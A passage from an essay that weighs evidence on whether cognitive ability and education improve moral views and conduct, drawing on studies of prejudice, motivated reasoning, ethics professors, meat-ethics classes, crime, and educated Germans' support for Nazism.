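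Opposing busing or hiring preferences isn't always self-interested. Many people object to them because they think the state should treat individuals alike whatever their race, or because they don't think the policies work. Wodtke tried to test both explanations. Abler people supported environmental laws that restrict individual freedom more than others did, which they shouldn't have done if they were simply more protective of that freedom. Ability also seemed to lower support for busing and hiring preferences more among people these policies affected personally, which it shouldn't have done if abler people only doubted that the policies worked. Each step up in ability (again, about two words) lowered the odds of supporting busing by about 15% among people without school-age children and about 24% among parents of school-age children. For hiring preferences, it lowered the odds by about 6%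 for most people and 34% for those who were out of work but not retired.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Parents may know more about what busing involves, and environmental laws are very different from racial ones. Two policies that might have been better tests, extra money for mostly black schools and tax breaks for businesses in black areas, came up in only one survey of 400 people, too few to show much either way. Housing is the clearest case. A law against discrimination by sellers requires little of white people beyond what most of them already say is right, but almost half of the most able third didn't support it.

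Wodtke also found that the link between ability and prejudice depended on when people were born. Among white Americans born around 1910, those with higher ability were just as likely as the rest to call black people lazy or to object to black neighbours. Clear differences appeared only among later generations, especially those born from 1950 onwards, who grew up during or after the civil rights movement. If ability itself weakened prejudice, it should have done so for the earlier generation too.

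His results include one exception. Even in the 1910 generation, people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to say that black and white children should attend the same schools, and that white people had no right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. This gives some support to the enlightenment theory, but they answered in the 1970s or later, so we don't know what they would have said in 1940.

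### The same numbers with two labels

If Wodtke is right, some people use their intelligence to defend their own side, as the learned defenders of slavery did. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of motivated reasoning.

They tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them the results of an invented study. In one version, the study was about a new skin cream. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses an example of the same kind of problem, with numbers that we can put into the skin-cream story:

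| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream helped, since about 25% of the people who used it got better (75 out of 298), compared with 16% of those who didn't (21 out of 128). It can look harmful because far more users got worse than got better, and because more than twice as many users as non-users got worse (223 compared with 107). But many more people used the cream than didn't, so we have to compare proportions.

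Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the data showed that the cream was harmful. Two further groups saw the numbers presented as a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. The column headings were again swapped for one group. The arithmetic was equally hard in all four versions, and the tempting shortcuts always gave the wrong answer.

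Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. About three-quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy got that problem right, compared with only 57% on the gun control problem.

Numeracy helped people find the right answer mainly when they would welcome it. When the data showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberal Democrats were about 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to interpret the data correctly. When the data showed that the ban increased crime, their advantage was only 11 points, which could be due to chance. Among conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the data showed an increase in crime and 3 points when they showed a reduction. As a result, people who would welcome the right answer were more likely to find it than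 people who wouldn't, by 45 points among the highly numerate and 25 points among the less numerate.

In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, a liberal who is good with numbers glances at the table, and the ban seems to have reduced crime. She expected that, so she stops there and gets it wrong. If the ban instead seems to have increased crime, she suspects a mistake, works out the proportions and finds one. A liberal who is bad with numbers may be just as suspicious, but can't find the mistake. Neither has to lie or ignore the evidence to be biased, because the bias is in how they decide when to stop checking.

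They add that this can be sensible for the individual. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but she could lose friends if she holds the wrong one. Clever people have as much reason as anyone to fit in, and they are better at finding arguments for the views that help them do so.

Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't prove that intelligence makes us more biased, as people often claim it does. The highly numerate were at least as accurate as the less numerate in every version. Their advantage was larger when the correct answer suited their politics, so their answers split further along political lines.

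### Later attempts to repeat it

The main result was never very precise. The 45-point and 25-point gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists later attempts to find the same pattern. Six failed, three had mixed results, and one, in Australia, succeeded. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which looked for the pattern in reasoning about the pandemic, is one of the six that failed. Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in early failed attempts were small and not typical of Americans.

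Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the whole country, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People showed some political bias, as they were about 9 points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the results leaned in the opposite direction from the original study, with a welcome answer raising accuracy by about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and by only 2 points among the rest.

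*Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that more numerate people treated two opposing studies more evenly, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected how much people favoured their own side.

Critics also dispute what the original result would mean even if it were correct. In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that people may be relying on their existing beliefs about the facts rather than protecting their political identity. Suppose a doctor reads a study that says smoking is good for the lungs. She will look hard for a mistake, and she should, because a great deal of evidence contradicts it. Republicans and Democrats read different news and start with different beliefs about guns, so a liberal who double-checks a surprising table may be doing so for the same reason as the doctor. If numerate people put more trust in what they already believe,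 they would end up further apart even if they had no loyalty to a party.

One result in the original paper fits this criticism. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work.

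Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they already believed and controlled for it. Existing beliefs added about 6 points when the right answer matched them, but controlling for them only reduced the effect of political identity from 9 points to 8, so they explain little of the political bias. Numeracy didn't increase the influence of either beliefs or political identity. On balance, the evidence now suggests that clever people are biased too, but that cleverness doesn't usually make the bias worse.

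### What ability improves and what it leaves open

Cognitive ability most clearly helps people get facts right, even unwelcome ones. This matters morally because many moral disputes are partly about facts. For example, whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends a lot on whether the lobster can feel it.

Cognitive ability probably also helps people foresee the consequences of what they do. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) compared what people expected to happen to their finances with what happened, every year for a decade. Those with the highest cognitive ability were 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest and about 35% less likely to be too optimistic, though they were also more likely to be too pessimistic. Predicting your own finances is very different from predicting how a new law will affect other people, but it uses some of the same skills.

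The evidence on consistency is more mixed. Royzman and colleagues cite research in which people who did well on puzzles like the bat and ball were better at judging a decision by what the person knew at the time rather than by how it turned out. That helps when deciding whether to blame a surgeon whose patient died. But Wodtke found that the gap between the principles people supported and the policies they supported was widest among the most able. Being able to spot an inconsistency doesn't mean you will look for one in your own views, particularly if removing it would mean giving something up.

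Cognitive ability seems to have much less influence on which values people start from. In three studies, *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) found that intelligence was unrelated to whether people chose to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas. This finding doesn't support the suspicion, held by some philosophers, that people who refuse to make the sacrifice just haven't thought it through.

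What able people come to value or expect of others also depends on where they live. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* looked at whether people in a UK sample of 24,140 think most others can be trusted. The paper disputes the idea that ability makes everyone more sociable and trusting to the same degree. According to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*, abler people are much more trusting in rich countries, but the link is considerably weaker in poorer ones. This makes sense if intelligence helps people learn what their surroundings are like, including whether strangers usually keep their word.

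Cognitive ability also doesn't settle whose interests count. Someone who cares only about his own country can work out exactly how a tariff will affect factory workers abroad and still see no reason to give their interests any weight.

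## Whether better moral judgement leads to better conduct

Premise 4, that better moral views produce better conduct, needs its own evidence because people often do things they believe are wrong. A man can be certain that he ought to visit his lonely father, explain why, and stay at home anyway. If most people are like him, schooling and intelligence could improve people's moral opinions without improving their behaviour.

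Good conduct isn't proof of good values either. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives everyone the right change because honesty is good for business. Someone like that will cheat when cheating pays better. So when more capable or better educated people behave well, we also need to know whether they have better values, or just more to lose, more foresight or more self-control.

### Ethics professors

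If thinking about morality improves conduct, professors who specialise in ethics should behave unusually well. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, tested this by surveying 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five American states. They asked how good or bad various acts were, and then asked the professors about their own behaviour. They also checked public voting records and sent out emails that looked like questions from students. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring the main results together:

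| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say that a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Votes per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to the emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

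Ethicists had the strictest views on meat and charity, but they did not clearly eat less meat or give more. In the one direct test of generosity, half the professors were promised that a charity of their choice would receive $10 if they returned the survey. The promise made no difference to ethicists, 59% of whom replied either way, but it raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%. Ethics books were also more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, though nobody knows who took them.

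The self-reports need some caution. Of the professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three fake ones, only 31% answered all three. Some said later that they had been thinking only of students whose names they recognised.

Across 17 measures, ethicists did the supposedly wrong thing 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%. The margin of error is narrow, so a large difference on this set of measures is unlikely. But the set is odd in giving a lot of weight to things like whispering during lectures and leaving cups behind. As Schwitzgebel and Rust point out, the measures don't cover whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology.

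The comparison also included only professors, so it can't show whether educated people behave better than others. It shows only that a career spent on moral questions seems to do little to improve a professor's conduct. Even this holds only if ethicists did not start out worse than other professors. If the subject attracts people who find it hard to be good, studying it might have brought them up to the average.

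Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several ways in which moral reflection could fail to improve conduct. It might have no effect on people's views or behaviour, lead them to moral truths that they then ignore, or mainly help them find excuses. The results on meat look like a case of people ignoring moral truths. But if reflection generally worked that way, ethicists' conduct should match their views less closely than other people's does, and overall it matched about equally well in all three groups. Ethicists were the most consistent group about voting and the least consistent about charity.

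Views did predict behaviour to some extent. Among all the professors, 27% of those who thought eating mammals was bad had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest. We would expect this difference if premise 4 were true, but also if people who like eating meat talk themselves into thinking that it's fine.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. The results on moral views were more mixed than in the American study, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors in other subjects. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on almost every issue. The exception was meat, where ethicists had stricter views and reported eating less of it. Even there, the difference between the American and European samples was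 much larger than the difference between ethicists and their colleagues, so professors' surroundings seem to have mattered more than their specialism.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see the American results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. (Whether ethicists' judgements deserve deference is another matter, since bad conduct doesn't make an argument wrong.)

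### A class about meat

Students may be easier to change than professors. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether a class on the ethics of meat changes what students eat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, given his results with ethicists. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the author of *The Expanding Circle*, expected students to buy less meat.

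Researchers divided students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing that the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could choose to watch a short video about farms. The other group did much the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then looked at what 495 of the students bought at campus restaurants before and after the class.

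Singer and Cokelet were right. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers found only one student who seemed to have become vegetarian, so most of the drop came from students cutting down a little. The drop lasted at least several weeks.

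Other results from the same experiment were less encouraging. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used them, and about 10% of the users in each group chose something without meat, although there were too few users to rule out a modest effect. The charity lesson may have backfired, since students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending.

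All the instructors who taught the lesson on meat were vegetarians, so students might have been copying someone they liked. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students and a mixture of instructors. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, while among students who had not taken the class it rose from 52% to 53%. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the instructor was a vegetarian. The main weakness is that the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class.

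It is less clear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College in which students in economics classes heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on their own health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then drifted back by the end of the year. But Andrew Jalil and the other economists who ran the experiment later looked at more than 100,000 meals over three years and found a fall of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal. Some of those students may have eaten less meat for their own health rather than for anyone else's sake.

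Premise 4 requires the change in views to cause the change in conduct, and at Riverside it seems to explain only part of it. In the second experiment, after the class, meat was in 35% of the larger purchases of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical and in 50% of those of other students. The class brought another 17% of students round to that view. Even if opinions caused the whole 15-point gap, this should have cut meat purchases by only 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points. The actual fall was about 9 points. The estimate is rough because it leaves out students whose opinion grew stronger without changing sides.

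One possibility is that the film of factory farms, which half the students in the second experiment watched, put some of them off meat without giving them a new moral belief. The film did not make students any more likely to think that eating meat was wrong. But among those who watched it, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37%. Among students who had only the reading and discussion, it fell from 50% to 47%, which could be chance.

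However, films don't reliably have this effect. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomised experiments. The film greatly changed what people intended to eat, but not what they ate.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings about students with those about ethicists. Perhaps people mostly behave like those around them. A class discussion may change students' idea of what their classmates do, whereas an ethicist's colleagues go on eating as before. Or perhaps philosophy changes people only once, and professors had already changed as students.

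### Tests of moral reasoning

Psychologists have also tried to measure how well people reason about morality and to find out whether better reasoners behave better. Much of this work follows Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral reasoning develops in stages, from self-interest, through respect for rules and laws, to general principles such as human rights.

The best-known test in this tradition is the Defining Issues Test. In one of its stories, described in the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, a doctor has to decide whether to give a frail, suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. The score depends on which considerations people rank as most important, not on what they think the doctor should do. Someone who worries mainly about whether the doctor would get into trouble would score lower than someone who asks who has the right to decide when a life should end.

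*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in moral reasoning scores between people of different ages and levels of schooling. But more schooling doesn't always raise scores. The paper also describes medical students whose moral reasoning got worse during their clinical years.

The link with behaviour is much weaker. Cecilia Villegas de Posada and Elvia Vargas-Trujillo combined the results of many studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between moral reasoning and conduct. That accounts for only 4% of the variation, and is about as strong as the link between cognitive ability and prejudice. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of nearly 16,000 offenders and found a correlation of the same size between more mature moral reasoning and a lower likelihood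 of reoffending. Moral emotions, such as guilt, had a correlation of only 0.11, so moral reasoning isn't useless here.

How people use their reasoning may also affect their conduct. *Moral disengagement and crime in adult prison population* reports a correlation of 0.26 between crime and moral disengagement, which is excusing your own harmful acts, for instance by telling yourself that insurance will cover the loss. Educated defenders of slavery did something similar when they compared it favourably with English coal mines.

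Another doubt is that the test may largely measure verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, gave it to adolescents whose ability was in the top 0.5% for their age. The adolescents did better than college freshmen four or five years older, but this seemed to be because of their verbal ability rather than greater moral maturity.

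Critics also say the test rewards liberal politics. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked people to take it again, answering as a left-wing radical would, and conservatives' scores went up. If conservatives had scored low because they were incapable of more advanced reasoning, pretending should not have raised their scores. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) describes a later experiment that also suggests the test is politically biased.

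On the other hand, pooled results from nearly 13,000 people show a correlation of only −0.07 between political orientation and moral reasoning. Han (2023) checked whether the questions in a shorter version of the test work the same way for people with different politics, religions and genders, and found no significant problems. This kind of check can find individual questions that are unfair to conservatives, but because it compares the questions with one another, it could miss the bias if every question were slightly unfair to them.

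*To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, considers the Defining Issues Test a candidate for the gold standard, but adds that it may be of little use for comparing morally mature people who hold different principles. If even the best available test predicts so little of what people do, either moral reasoning has a small effect on conduct or nobody has yet found a good way to measure moral reasoning.

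### School and crime

Optimists have better evidence from crime. The economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti (2004) estimated the effect of schooling on crime using changes in how long American states made pupils stay in school. Cavaille and Marshall later used a similar method to study views on immigration. An extra year of schooling reduced a white man's chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points and a black man's by about 0.4. These effects are sizeable because only a small share of men are in prison at any time. When average schooling in a state rose by a year, arrests fell by about 11%.

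Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist found something similar in Sweden, where a reform lengthened compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Each extra year of schooling made men about 7% less likely to have a criminal conviction and about 15% less likely to go to prison. Selection is unlikely to explain these results.

But this could happen without anyone becoming kinder. Lochner and Moretti think much of the effect comes from higher wages. A man with a steady job has less reason to steal a car and more to lose if he goes to prison.

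School also keeps teenagers busy. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared ordinary school days with days when pupils were off for teacher training. On school days, juveniles committed 14% less property crime but 28% more violent crime, presumably because school brings together teenagers who don't get on. Brian Bell, Rui Costa and Stephen Machin studied American reforms between 1980 and 2010 and concluded that most of the lasting fall in crime came from keeping teenagers off the streets at the age when criminal careers often start, and little of it from what they learned.

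One way to separate values from incentives is to look at crimes for which education is useful. If schooling made people more honest, it should reduce fraud and embezzlement as well as burglary. Lochner found that white-collar crime falls much less with education, if it falls at all. This isn't conclusive, since an accountant has many more chances to embezzle than a labourer, and may resist most of them. There is also some evidence that schooling does improve values, since Lochner and Moretti found large reductions in murder and assault, which seldom make anyone richer. But a man with a good job loses more by going to prison, whatever his crime, and schooling may also teach people to control their tempers.

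People with higher cognitive ability also commit fewer crimes, or at least are convicted of fewer. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) studied about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken cognitive tests at 18, when they were assessed for military service. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong when full brothers were compared, so much of it probably comes from the families the men grew up in.

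The link between lower intelligence and crime seems to be real, at least for ordinary delinquency, and not just a result of cleverer offenders being harder to catch. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in New Zealand by comparing delinquent teenagers known to the police with others who admitted to similar offences but had never been caught. The two groups had about the same IQ scores.

Better conduct still doesn't tell us much about values. Two men in a bar might each want to hit someone. One pictures the police arriving, the trial and his children visiting him in prison, so he goes home. The other hits someone. The first man behaved better, but he wanted the same thing.

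### Cooperation between able people

Experiments with games make it easier to see why people behave well. In a 2019 study by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, people took a test of abstract reasoning and then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others who had similar scores.

In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 48 points each. If neither does, they get 25 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 12 and the other gets 50. After every round there is a 75% chance that the same two players will play another round, so a game lasts four rounds on average.

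Someone who thinks only of the current round should never cooperate, because he gets more by refusing, whatever the other player does. But suppose his partner will cooperate until the first time he refuses, and never again after that. If he always cooperates, he can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If he refuses from the start, he gets 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the remaining three, for a total of 125, so he gains 2 points in the first round but loses 69 over the other three.

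At first, the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. With practice, the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate most of the time, while the others did not. Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008 when he compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the college entrance test.

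This result gives some reason to hope that smarter societies will be more peaceful, and it fits McCluskey's expectation that the beings who come to dominate the world will cooperate with one another. It is weaker evidence that those beings will be kind. Even a player who cares only about his own points has reason to cooperate in this game, and abler players may have noticed this more quickly. When Proto and colleagues made the games likely to end sooner, so that cooperation was less beneficial, the abler groups cooperated much less.

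Proto and colleagues also grouped people by personality. Agreeableness, which includes being considerate and trusting, is the trait closest to good values. People who scored high on it cooperated more at first, but the difference soon disappeared. Intelligence, which includes the ability to see where a strategy leads, had a lasting effect on cooperation.

A self-interested player also has no reason to cooperate with someone who can't punish him. If his partner had to cooperate whatever happened, he would earn 50 points a round by never cooperating, and a cleverer player would work this out sooner. Slaveholders, who had whips and armed neighbours, were in roughly this position.

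### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is the clearest case in which people seem to have moral knowledge without moral concern. It is a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of guilt, which psychologists usually assess from an interview and a person's records. Psychopaths commit far more than their share of violent crime. The psychologists Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record, and found that all three groups gave much the same answers. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

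Some people doubt that psychopaths know right from wrong. Small children can tell that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders in British high-security hospitals didn't make this distinction. They said that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission, and they seldom mentioned harm to the victim when they explained why. So they may have learned which acts are forbidden without understanding why those acts are wrong.

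Blair also suggested a simpler explanation, that the men wanted to be released and thought it safest to condemn everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive by telling prisoners that most people considered exactly eight of 16 listed acts wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others did, although some features of psychopathy, including emotional coldness, were associated with slightly worse performance.

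Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the research in 2018 and found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a small difference in judgement is unlikely to explain a large difference in conduct. But people may be able to sort right acts from wrong ones without much understanding, just as a colour-blind person can learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red. Defenders of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, can say that psychopaths talk about wrongness in this second-hand way.

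If that is right, psychopaths lack some moral understanding as well as concern, and a higher IQ doesn't seem to supply either. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined studies of psychopathy and cognitive ability and found almost no relationship between the two.

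## How educated groups have judged particular moral questions

Aaronson calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that most Nazis with PhDs and professorships were mediocrities who resented their better colleagues, and that those colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, despised Hitler's ideas. He names two physicists, Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, as rare exceptions. He also thinks the better side won partly because its morals attracted cleverer people. His argument is about first-rate scholars, whereas premise 3 is about educated people in general, so the two groups need to be checked separately.

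### Educated Germans and the Nazi party

In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (2026), Bosshart, Deter and colleagues analysed the records of about 11 million Nazi party members, about one German adult in six. Members of educated professions joined at much higher rates. The historian Michael Kater's older estimate for doctors is 45%. A 2023 study in The Lancet puts the figure at 50 to 65% of non-Jewish doctors, according to *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023). In *Der Anteil der NSDAP-Mitglieder unter den zahnärztlichen Hochschullehrern*, Groß, Westemeier and Bitterich searched the archives for 300 dentists who taught at universities. They also quote two estimates for academics in general, neither of which rests on a systematic count. The figure for pharmacologists comes from *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology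 in Germany*, and the one for physicists from *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*.

| Group | Share who joined the Nazi party |
|---|---|
| All German adults | about 17% |
| Doctors | 45% to 65% |
| University professors | about 40% |
| All university teachers | about 67% |
| University teachers of dentistry | 62% |
| Heads of pharmacology institutes | 63% |
| Nuclear physicists | 56% |

The table exaggerates the difference, because most party members were men and so were most doctors and professors. If nearly all the members were men, about a third of German men joined, which is still a lower rate than for any profession in the table.

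Many of these people may have joined to protect their careers. Most of the dental academics who joined did so in the first weeks after Hitler took power. But academics could refuse. At least two heads of pharmacology institutes kept their posts from 1933 to 1945 without joining. The historian Rüdiger Hachtmann, reviewing Michael Grüttner's history of the universities under Hitler, reports that 53% of the scholars who obtained chairs in 1937 and 1938 were not members. (Some of them may have wanted to join and been unable to, since the party admitted few new members between May 1933 and May 1937.)

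People who joined the Nazi Party before Hitler took power had less to gain from joining than those who joined later, so their membership is better evidence of what educated Germans believed. In late 1932 the party had about 850,000 members, about 2% of adults or at most 4% of men. About 7% of doctors were members just before Hitler became chancellor, and 12% of dentists were in 1933.

Groß and colleagues give several reasons why dentists were drawn to the Nazi Party. Their incomes had fallen, and many of them were already antisemitic. The Nazis flattered them with a role in "racial hygiene". Dentists with degrees also wanted to defend the standing of those degrees against a larger profession of practitioners trained as craftsmen, and the two groups competed to please the regime.

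German students moved towards Nazism earlier than the public did. The Nazi student league won a majority in the student elections at Erlangen in November 1929, when the party had won under 3% of the vote in the latest national election. Erlangen was an unusually early stronghold, but in July 1931 a Nazi became head of the national students' union, a year and a half before Hitler became chancellor.

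Their teachers were mostly nationalists of an older kind. Austermann (2021), reviewing a book by the historian Ulrich Herbert, reports that about two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 professors in the Weimar Republic were German nationalists who despised its democracy. According to Hachtmann, most university teachers welcomed Hitler's successes abroad and began to distance themselves only in 1942 or 1943, when the war was going badly.

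### Doctorates in the killing units

The SS, the Nazi Party's elite force, sent mobile units into the occupied Soviet Union, where they murdered more than a million people, most of them Jews. After the war, an American court in Nuremberg tried some of the units' leaders. The judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, lists eight lawyers, a university professor, a dentist, an art expert and an opera singer among the defendants. The judges remarked that nobody could blame a lack of formal education for what these men had done.

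The Berlin headquarters that directed the units was also led largely by educated people. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *Generation of the Unbound* (2002) summarises a study of about 400 of its leading officials. Most had degrees, many had doctorates, and they came from the ordinary middle class rather than the margins of society. Nearly all also served in the killing units or similar commands in occupied territory.

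These facts show that education does not always prevent atrocity. They are weaker evidence that education made people more likely to take part, because the leaders of almost any German ministry would have included many doctors of law, and the SS required its higher ranks to have some education. To learn whether graduates were more willing to kill, we would need to know how many graduates and non-graduates had the chance and refused.

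Bosshart and colleagues found that as the Nazi Party grew, its members came to resemble the general population, but SS members as a whole remained younger and better educated, and were more likely to wear Nazi badges in their membership photographs. Education also seems to have mattered locally. When party membership surged in March 1933, it rose most where the existing members included a teacher, with a smaller extra increase where they included a doctor. Bosshart and colleagues don't claim that the teachers caused the increase, but people may have taken a teacher's membership as a sign that the party was respectable.

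### Eminent scholars and the freedom to leave

None of this directly answers Aaronson, who could say that a typical doctor or professor is not a first-rate thinker. As Dung summarizes the argument, most outstanding researchers, unlike much of the population, quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

But most of those who left had been forced out. *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* (Grüttner, 2022) describes a purge that affected about a fifth of academic staff. According to Holistic Primary Care's report on the Lancet study, the regime dismissed 80% of its targets for being Jewish and 20% as political enemies. So only about 4% of all academics were dismissed as political enemies.

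The Nazis' victims included 11 Nobel laureates, among them Albert Einstein, and this is a large part of why eminent scholars seem more likely to have opposed Hitler. A Jewish physicist didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that wanted to get rid of him. A fair test would compare eminent scholars whom the Nazis would have accepted with ordinary scholars in the same position.

Physics offers a test of this kind. Six physicists who lived in Germany when Hitler took power had no Jewish ancestry and had won a Nobel Prize by the end of that year. Four of them, Planck, Heisenberg, Max von Laue and Erwin Schrödinger, were not Nazis, and Schrödinger gave up his chair in Berlin and left. The other two, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, had publicly supported Hitler since 1924. That share is close to the estimate for professors in general, but six people are too few to settle anything.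 Lenard and Stark hated Einstein's fame, which fits Aaronson's description of resentful men, but they were not second-rate.

Heisenberg is also a less obvious exception than Aaronson suggests. He never joined the Nazi Party, and in November 1933 he stayed away from a Nazi teachers' rally in Leipzig that the philosopher Martin Heidegger attended, but he later worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project. Whether he counts as an exception depends on whether backing Nazism means believing in it or working for it.

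Aaronson adds that the Allies had all the philosophers "who wrote clearly and made sense", and that Heidegger was the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. The claim is hard to test, because he can disqualify anyone who turned out badly as unclear or senseless. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic and wrote very clearly, is a difficult case for him. In a diary from 1924, the year before he died, Frege expressed sympathy for the far right and regretted that Jews had equal political rights.

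Leaving also took money, contacts and a job offer, which famous scientists could get more easily than others. Hachtmann reports that of 1,199 university teachers the regime dismissed, 480 stayed in Germany. *Arnold Scholz* (2026) describes how Scholz, a mathematician, stayed and struggled to find paid teaching. In 1935 an informant reported that he was politically unreliable and did not want to understand National Socialism. If we judge people's morals by who emigrated, we leave out people like him.

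Some scholars disapproved in private. The biochemist Otto Meyerhof wrote to a colleague in England in May 1933 that German professors were ashamed of the expulsions but were showing unusual cowardice. Keeping their disapproval private was a failure of premise 4 rather than premise 3.

The evidence partly supports Aaronson. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025) says that the regime put loyalty above academic qualifications when choosing university heads, which led to bad appointments. So some Nazi academics probably owed their positions to politics. But Hachtmann adds that from about 1936, universities gave scholarly merit more weight when filling chairs.

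Aaronson is also right that refugees helped the Allies, above all in building the atomic bomb. This shows that a tolerant country can gain clever people, which could be true even if cleverness did not make people more tolerant. The Allies were also not all tolerant. The Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army, had imprisoned its leading theoretical physicist, Lev Landau, for a year before the war.

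### Eugenics

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who had children, was a respectable cause among scientists and reformers in the early twentieth century. The vice-presidents of the first international eugenics congress, held in London in 1912, included Winston Churchill and Alexander Graham Bell. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb supported eugenics, and hundreds of American colleges taught it.

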